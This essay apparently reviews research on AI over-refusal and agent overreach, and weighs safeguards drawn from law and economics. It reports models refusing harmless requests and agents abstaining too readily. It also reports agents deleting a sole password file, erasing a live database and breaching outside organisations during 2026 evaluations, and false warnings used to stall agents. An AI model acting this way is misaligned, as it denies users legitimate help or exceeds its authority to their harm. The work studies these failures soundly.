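A common way to teach refusal is to train a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tried this on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mixing 1,000 such pairs with 20,000 ordinary exchanges. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest about 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A typical one asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a program.

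Lu and colleagues explain this by how training on one request affects the response to another. If *x* is a harmful request in the training data and *x*′ is some other request, then

change in P(refuse | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

where *K* measures how similarly the two requests act on the model's parameters. *K* stayed high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse the first taught it to refuse the second. Even ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms, had a refusal probability of about 10% for part of the smallest model's training. Che and colleagues found the same kind of spillover when penalties for wrong answers to hard questions stopped a model answering easy ones.

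In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harm from their training requests and kept everything else, to see which parts of a harmful request lead a model to refuse harmless ones. For example, they changed a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one to open the cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 4% of these harmless versions. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When training also included ordinary exchanges, weighted four times as heavily as the harmful requests, it still refused 71%, or 45% if the wording only loosely resembled that of the harmful requests.

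Adding more ordinary exchanges is therefore an inefficient remedy. In another test, Xue and colleagues trained the model on harmful requests and about 22,000 ordinary instructions. It then refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from none before the training. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with just 248 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, it refused 1%. But the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1% to 8% on one test, and to 2% or 3% on two others.

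These are exaggerated versions of the problem, since no deployed chatbot refuses most school mathematics, but they still show that training can correct wrongful refusals only if it includes the kinds of requests a model is likely to refuse wrongly. Lu and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, by training the model to tell harmful requests from their harmless look-alikes before teaching it to refuse anything. They report that this reduced over-refusal and kept most of the safety benefit. In signal detection terms, this training raises the model's sensitivity, whereas changing the penalties only moves its threshold.

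### The 0.89 correlation

Researchers often cite a correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety and its over-refusal as evidence that making a model safer makes it less helpful. The figure comes from *OR-Bench*, for which Cui and colleagues used one language model to write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models voted to remove any that were still harmful, which left 80,000 requests. The researchers then tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest of these and on 600 harmful requests.

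Models that refused harmful requests more often usually refused harmless ones more often too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude models refused the most requests of both kinds, and Mistral models accepted most requests of both kinds. Later versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer harmless requests than earlier versions did, but also fewer harmful ones.

Both rankings count refusals, so a model that refuses readily will rank near the top of each. The correlation suggests that these models differed more in their threshold for refusing than in how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation describes models from about 2023 and 2024, and newer models in the study tended to refuse fewer harmless requests than their predecessors. Refusal rates on the hard requests also overstate how often users meet a refusal, because Cui and colleagues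 selected these requests from those that several leading models had already refused.

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models (−0.032, *p* = 0.89). The *p*-value matches the older correlation only by coincidence. The table shows four of their models on requests from *OR-Bench*.

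| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama refused far more harmless requests than Qwen without being any safer, and Airavata did badly on both over-refusal and safety. The two studies are compatible because Hasan and Biswas counted harmful replies, so a model could pass by answering a hostile prompt harmlessly. Many of their models also gave hardly any harmful replies, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. Their two automated judges often disagreed about what was harmful, though they largely agreed on over-refusal.

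Over-refusal also affects some users more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B refused a user who had only said they were proud to be Jewish.

A refusal can also be wrong when the request does involve breaking a rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help getting round rules, including one from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. They considered most of the rules unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. Across 18 configurations of recent models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, the models refused 75.4% of the requests about such rules. They engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience in 57.5% of cases, so failure to notice that reason cannot explain most of the refusals.

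Calling those refusals mistakes is a moral judgement. Pattison and colleagues used one language model to generate the cases and another to screen out those where a reasonable person might defend the rule. A developer might still prefer that a chatbot not decide which rules its users may break, since it has only the user's account.

### Omission bias and a preference for "no"

When people ask a model for advice, its preference for inaction can influence what they do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder put 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models chose inaction more often than people did when breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm. A second study with 474 people found the same omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended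 to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question.

If a user asks a model "Should I report my colleague?" and then "Should I keep quiet about it?", and the model says no both times, it has advised the user first to keep quiet and then to report the colleague. The second answer advises the user to act, so the model isn't being cautious by saying no.

Both biases persisted in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a roommate, but the human participants showed neither in these cases, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned for chat, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases likely arise from fine-tuning for chatbots.

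That is reasonable evidence about where the biases enter, though it comes from one family of models. Fine-tuning for chat teaches politeness, obedience and refusal together, so the comparison cannot show that penalties for harmful answers are responsible. The bias towards "no" might instead be a habit of phrasing learned from examples of refusal.

### How developers price both errors

Some developers now try to reduce the reward for needless refusals during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that scores the model's reply instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Replies that break the safety rules are penalised according to how serious the breach is. Replies within the rules get a higher reward the more helpful they are, so a refusal that offers a safe alternative scores better than a bare one. *Health-ORSC-Bench*,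 by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, tests for safe completions in medicine, which give general guidance on a borderline question without details that would enable harm.

Adding a middle option changes the threshold for acting. Suppose that a full answer is worth 1 if the user's purpose is innocent and −4 if it isn't, and that a refusal is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the purpose is innocent, the model should answer when *p* exceeds 0.8. Now suppose that it can also give a general answer worth 0.4 whatever the user's purpose. A full answer is better only when

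*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0.4

or when *p* exceeds 0.88. The model should never refuse, but it should be slightly more reluctant to give full details. If even general guidance helps some malicious users, refusing can again be best when *p* is low.

Safe completion can also hide underperformance. If a nurse needs an exact dose and gets a paragraph of general advice, the model has failed her, but an evaluator who counts only refusals will record a success.

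Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm and that failing to help usually has downsides, though they are sometimes worth accepting. It suggests that Claude imagine many different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others, and grant some even if most senders have bad intentions.

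This is the threshold rule in words. Refusing a request because one sender in a million is malicious implies a threshold of about 0.999999, which makes sense only if the harm is about a million times the benefit to an innocent user. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, which Claude can always satisfy by refusing, much as a robot can stay within a limit on collisions by standing still, but it adds that refusal isn't automatically safe in other respects.

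Both documents state what the developers intend. How far the developers succeed depends partly on whether the graders used in training detect needless refusals as reliably as harmful replies.

### Coding agents that do more than asked

Coding agents can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues call an action overeager if the user's request did not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. In symbols,

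overeager(*a*) = *a* ∉ *A* and (*a* changes the system or *a* reads a sensitive file)

where *A* is the set of authorised actions. An agent that considers deleting a file and decides against it has done nothing overeager.

In one test, agents had to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old file containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it. They would all have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the rubbish was gone. Similar losses have occurred outside the laboratory. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent working in Cursor, a code editor, erased the live database of a company, PocketOS, along with its backup.

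They ran 500 such scenarios about 7,500 times in all. In the paired comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code never overreached when the request stated what the agent could touch, but it overreached in 17.1% of runs when the request left this out. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model they could compare. Agents mostly respected the limits they were told about, so much of the overreach seems to come from misjudging what the user would allow.

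An agent's behaviour also depends on its framework, the software that connects a language model to its tools and controls when the agent stops to ask the user. Three permissive frameworks had overreach rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework.

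*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 20 combinations of four frameworks and five models, with 500 runs of each. In 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, the agent overreached while doing a harmless task. Rates ranged from 4.8% for Google's Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

The 19.51% is not the risk in an ordinary coding job, because *SNARE* searches for situations that cause trouble. It divides its scenarios into 120 types, according to the kind of overreach and how the user expresses consent. If an agent has overreached in *k* of *n* runs of one type, the program's average estimate of the rate for that type is

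(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The program first tests each of 24 kinds of overreach a minimum number of times. It then draws a random value around each kind's estimated overreach rate and runs more tests of the kinds with the highest values. Four overreaches in five runs give an estimate of 0.71, and one in five gives 0.29. The program also modifies the scenarios to put more pressure on the agent.

The framework accounted for 56.1% of the variation in rates between the 20 combinations, and the underlying model for 20.8%. The remaining 23.1% came from the interaction between them, meaning that some models did unusually well or badly in particular frameworks. Testing a model in only one framework can therefore be misleading.

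But the two studies differ on which framework is safest. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first and the highest single rate in the second. The second study also counted files that the agent added without being asked, and its search produced different scenarios for each combination, so the studies did not measure quite the same thing. They are much better evidence that the choice of framework matters than they are a guide to which one to use.

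### Tasks an agent should leave alone

A test that contains only opportunities for overreach would give a perfect score to an agent that did nothing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs only by a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a tool that fails. The agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and explicitly declines or asks for clarification on the changed one.

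An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *a* would pass a pair with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
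| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leaders tied but behaved quite differently. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining than at acting. Progress on one kind of error evidently does not bring progress on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly by abstaining more reliably, whereas the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at abstaining.

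The average gap of about 21 points between acting and abstaining overstates how reckless the agents were. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took no critical action but never said it was stopping. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures because the user gets no useful warning. Counting them as abstentions would raise the abstention rate to about 78% and remove most of the gap.

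Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate, from the scores in the table, of how each model weighed the two kinds of error. If a completed sound task is a hit and a failure to abstain is a false alarm, Gemini 3 Flash behaved as though missing a task were about 2.6 times as bad as acting when it shouldn't, while Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as though the two errors were about equally bad. The silent halts make the estimated bias towards acting too high, and sound tasks that an agent was unable to do make it too low.

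An agent that followed the threshold rule would need more certainty before taking an action with serious consequences. These agents did not seem to do this. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

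In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only along the way, the agent had seen that reason in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway. Each model attempted each task only once, and developers have since released newer models.

### A general instruction to be cautious

In the preprint *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested how telling agents to be more careful, a seemingly easy remedy for overreach, affects them when they encounter false warnings. He took 51 task pairs from *AgentAbstain* and counted how often an agent completed a sound task without a false warning but abandoned it when one was present.

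| Model | Wrongful abstention, usual instructions | Wrongful abstention, told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the sound tasks with or without the instruction, as long as there was no false warning. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have concluded that the extra caution had no downside. The extra caution also makes the agent easy to obstruct on purpose, since a false warning can stop legitimate work.

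In a smaller test with 15 pairs, Xiao told the agents to check warnings against reliable records before abandoning a task, and labelled how trustworthy each source was. Gemini 3 Flash then completed all the tasks with false warnings, up from 13% under the cautious instruction, and GPT-5.4 completed 73%, up from 33%. The method relies on labels and records that an attacker cannot alter, and in another setting it did not reliably keep confidential material private.

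Most of the results come from a single run of each task, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the increase for Gemini 3 Flash is too large to be sampling noise, and the other two models changed in the same direction. A general instruction raises the threshold for acting in every case, including those where the agent could have found out that nothing was wrong.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

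Several of the most serious cases of overreach in 2026 involved agents that laboratories were testing or training. In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

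In September, OpenAI shelved the public release, planned for October, of a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Because overreach in testing stopped the launch, OpenAI has a commercial reason to correct it.

These cases may have occurred because training rewarded the models for completing tasks and did not penalise them enough for how they did so, but this is a conjecture. METR's finding comes closest to supporting it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. But we cannot tell from an agent's aim which part of its training produced it. Anthropic's cases have a simpler partial explanation, since an agent in a badly configured test may not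 know that its target is real.

The mechanism is at least possible, since Li and Shi's small agents broke far more rules when training rewarded only the outcome than when it also penalised violations. But those experiments are weak evidence of why far more capable models broke into other people's systems.

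## Safe harbours, duties to act and permission to ask

The agent in the earlier worked example gained 1 from a warranted action and lost 4 from an unwarranted one. Because nobody punished its omissions, it acted only when at least 80% sure, although the right threshold was 50%. Its principal could restore the 50% threshold either by cutting the penalty for unwarranted action from 4 to 1 or by raising the penalty for omission from 0 to 3. But a lower penalty for unwarranted action also gives the agent less reason to be careful, and a penalty for omission works only if someone detects omissions.

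### Protecting honest mistakes

A safe harbour spares an agent a penalty if it meets certain conditions. One of the best known is in aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain and told their company, but had no good way to warn pilots elsewhere. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days normally escapes the penalty, provided the violation involved no accident or crime.

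This protection lowers the penalty for admitting a mistake but probably has little effect on how boldly pilots fly. Denmark introduced similar protection for air traffic controllers in 2001, and reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980. Known cases of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled, most likely because controllers had not reported such cases before. The increase in reports is good evidence that fear had suppressed them, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

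Good Samaritan laws protect people who help in an emergency. The older kind shields rescuers from being sued for ordinary negligence. A newer American kind protects people from prosecution for drug possession if they call for help during an overdose. Daniel Rees and colleagues, in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, compared US states before and after they passed overdose laws. Laws that made the antidote naloxone easier to obtain were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths. The estimate for Good Samaritan laws was about as large but not statistically significant. A safe harbour may not change what bystanders expect if they don't know about it or don't trust the police to follow it.

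An experiment on lending shows that timid agents don't always need a lower penalty. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, paid Indian loan officers to assess past applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. In each session an officer judged six files: four loans that borrowers had repaid, one that had defaulted and one application the lender had turned down.

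The basic contract paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 for declining. An officer who cared only about this money would approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. That threshold is much too low for a bank, which usually loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan. A second contract paid officers for every loan they approved, and a third rewarded good loans and penalised defaults more strongly.

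Under the third contract, officers examined the files more carefully and detected more of the bad loans. Profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, while lending fell only slightly. Payment for every approval reduced profit by up to 5%. It also led officers to give applicants better risk ratings, even though the ratings did not affect the officers' pay.

In some sessions, Cole and colleagues gave loan officers 200 rupees that they could lose by approving bad loans. This relaxed the officers' limited liability and so raised the penalty for error, which is the opposite of what a safe harbour does. The officers worked harder and lent more conservatively, but profitability changed only moderately. When the researchers delayed payment by three months, the officers' effort fell by 5% to 14%.

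The penalty for defaults did not stop officers from lending, probably because the same contract paid them well for good loans, which India's public banks do not do. Li and Shi paired penalties with credits when training software agents for a similar reason. However, nobody in the experiment risked a corruption inquiry, and a typical session paid only about one and a half times an officer's hourly wage.

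### Duties to rescue

In most of the United States, a passer-by with no special responsibility may legally watch a stranger drown. Many European countries require people to help when they can do so without serious danger, and in Germany the penalty for not helping can be a year in prison. Vermont has had such a duty since 1967, with a maximum fine of $100.

In *Rescue Without Law* (2006), the legal scholar David Hyman looked for the effects of laws that impose a duty to rescue. He found fewer than two documented cases a year nationwide of people failing to attempt a safe and easy rescue, compared with hundreds of rescues. He saw no clear sign that the few states with a duty to rescue did better than the others. If almost everyone already helps, a legal duty can change little. But few people report a failure to rescue, so his count is surely too low.

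A duty to rescue also gives people who did nothing a reason to hide that they were present, so investigators can lose a witness. The duty is easier to enforce against someone whose post is on record, such as a lifeguard. Both Prendergast's random checks of police files and the UN's performance rules for peacekeepers rely on such records.

### When one task is easier to measure

A principal who can't detect omissions may do better to weaken incentives altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with a worker who divides his attention between two tasks. In a simple version, he chooses efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

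α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for each task and *C* is the cost to him of his total effort. An hour on either task is equally tiring, so he spends all his time on whichever pays more. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is 0, and any pay for the first draws all his effort away from the second. If both rates are 0, he has no reason to favour either task and can follow his employer's priorities, provided he will do some work for a fixed wage.

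Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder at teaching basic skills but neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, a guard whose manager counts only complaints will put his effort into avoiding complaints.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that some pay practices fit the theory. For example, franchise owners have strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned shops receive a fixed wage. These examples don't test the theory against other explanations. A fixed wage also has a drawback, which may explain some of the unchanged loan renewals in India's banks.

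Their other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to someone else. A shop could have one employee handle the paperwork and another watch the aisles. But when a guard decides whether to stop a customer, overreach and underperformance are two possible errors in a single decision, so the shop can't split them between two employees.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

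Suppose the agent in the worked example is 70% sure that action is warranted. It should act, but it will be wrong three times in ten. If its principal punishes every bad result but never a failure to act, acting earns 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average, so the agent holds back. If the principal punishes only actions taken on less than 50% certainty, acting earns 0.7 on average. The principal can then set the threshold directly instead of balancing two penalties.

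To do this, the principal must work out what the agent knew at the time, usually after learning the outcome. The agent may also write its records to please the reviewer, or delay acting while it collects them, as a UN unit did at Malakal.

Psychologists distinguish accountability for the process of a decision from accountability for its outcome. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. They need to know about the audience before they make up their minds, because afterwards they tend to defend their decision. In several experiments, accountability for outcomes alone led to worse judgements.

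A longer test in 2017 complicated this. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their methods or both. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods shared more useful knowledge, and those who answered for both kept some of both advantages.

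Forecasters make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right, so their results are good evidence of their skill. A street officer makes few serious arrests in a year, and a peacekeeping commander may face only one attack during a tour. Luck accounts for much of the result in such jobs, so the case for judging the decision rather than the result is stronger.

### Asking first

An agent that can consult its principal has a third option besides acting and holding back. Let *k* be the loss from the delay and attention that asking requires, and suppose the principal always gives the right answer. Asking then earns *pG* − *k*. It is better than acting when (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *k*, and better than holding back when *p*(*G* + *M*) is greater than *k*. With *G* = 1, *H* = 4, *M* = 3 and *k* = 0.4, the agent should ask whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9.

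| Chance that action is warranted | Act | Hold back | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.75 | −0.15 | −0.35 | Hold back |
| 30% | −2.50 | −0.90 | −0.10 | Ask |
| 70% | −0.50 | −2.10 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.75 | −2.85 | 0.55 | Act |

If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across 200 cases, this agent asks 160 questions. A principal with time to answer only 40 should want those where *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, because the agent's own best guess is worth least there. If models reported their confidence accurately, as Che and colleagues propose, a developer could choose this range after training. An agent that loses nothing by asking will ask about everything, especially if the answer also moves the blame to someone else.

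If the principal starts approving requests without much thought, asking loses its value. Suppose the principal approves every warranted request and a share *b* of the unwarranted ones. At *p* = 0.7, the agent then earns 0.3 − 1.2*b* by asking. When *b* reaches two-thirds, this is −0.5, the same as acting without asking.

People approved about that share of unrequested actions in one part of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study analysed data from 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Its tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

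One group approved or denied every action. A second group ruled only on the actions that a language model referred to them. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
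| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of questions | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, although they felt as much in control as the others. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent proposed an action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. For private data, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, because they did not know which actions were coming. Elsewhere, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

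Being asked too many questions can't by itself explain this result, because the group that answered all 18 approved the smallest share of the overreach. Yan could not determine why the rule-writers approved more. The rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules referred to them, so the approval rates aren't strictly comparable. The gap in blocking between the rule-writers and the group with the referring model was also no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

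Some approvals may not have been mistakes. A user has the authority to buy travel insurance he forgot to request, and no real money was at stake. But participants had said beforehand what they would want in similar cases. Their rules later referred to them 56 overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

The language model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the second group, along with three necessary ones. Blocking those ten instead would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions. Whether blocking is better than asking depends on the harms, and most of the overreach in this simulated day was minor.

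### Limits on how often an AI acts and what it knows

A principal who can't check individual decisions can still limit how often an agent acts. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who lets an AI decide which patients to treat. Treatment scores 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer doesn't know whether the AI has the same aims or opposite ones, but can fix the share of patients it treats and limit the information it receives.

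Suppose treatment would help 8 of 18 patients. If the AI knows everything and must treat 8, a well-meaning AI picks the right ones and scores 8, while a hostile one treats 8 of the other 10 and scores −8. Requiring a different number of treatments doesn't improve this trade-off. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted information, each point added to the best-case score along the frontier of best designs lowers the worst-case score by a point.

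Now suppose the designer withholds some information, so that treatment would help at least a third of any set of patients the AI can single out. The AI must treat three patients. In the best case it helps all three and scores 3. In the worst, it helps one and harms two, and scores −1. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 values this at

(5/8 × −1) + (3/8 × 3) = 0.5

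compared with −2 for the first arrangement and 0 for treating nobody.

The best restriction is therefore one-sided. When treatment usually does harm, the AI should be free to learn who will clearly benefit, but not who will clearly suffer, because a hostile AI could use that knowledge to choose victims. When treatment usually helps, the reverse holds. Designers should also start by delegating in groups where treatment is about as likely to help as to harm.

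The treatment rate in the model is a quota that the AI must meet but not exceed, so it guards against under-action as well as overreach. But a quota is safe only if the designer knows roughly how many cases warrant action. Some Colombian commanders demanded a set number of kills without knowing this, and some of their soldiers met the quota by killing civilians.

Withholding the right information is harder in practice than in the model, where the designer can choose data with exactly the desired limits. A capable AI might infer from a patient's notes what the designer had removed. An AI is also unlikely to be perfectly loyal or perfectly hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang leave the cases in between to later work.

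### Where unequal weights helped

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulations where language-model agents competed at marketing on social media, running chatbots and fishing in a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a successful report removed the accused. Some badly behaved agents used false reports to remove honest competitors.

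To counter this, the researchers gave each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *v* is the number of its reports that a checking program found valid, *f* the number it found false, and *k* the weight on false reports. Everyone starts at 2/3. With *k* = 1, an agent needs two valid reports to recover from its first false one. With *k* = 3 it needs six, and a second false report raises the total to 18.

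Ye and Steinhardt tested weights (*k*) of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in nine combinations of setting and bad behaviour, measuring how well each weight removed rule-breakers while sparing honest agents. A weight of 3 was best in six of the nine combinations. A weight of 1 was never best, but it did better than each of the harsher weights, 5 and 7, in five combinations. With only four runs per combination, some of these differences are probably noise. The weighting was also not fully equal even at *k* = 1, because each further false report carried a larger penalty than the one before.

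A separate test supports the same conclusion. The system did worse in 10 of 12 comparisons when every valid and false report counted equally than when it used *k* = 3 and rising penalties. Removing any agent whose report the checker rejected worked very well against agents that filed false reports constantly. In one setting, though, it did worse than removing agents at random, because it punished honest mistakes as severely as deliberate abuse.

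The extra weight on false reports makes sense because they can remove innocent competitors, and because a dishonest agent could otherwise hide them among valid ones. It also reduces only the reporting agent's influence, so an honest agent that makes a mistake stays in the competition. However, the weights apply only to reports, so an agent that ignores every violation keeps its starting reputation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could occasionally require each agent to review a randomly chosen competitor.
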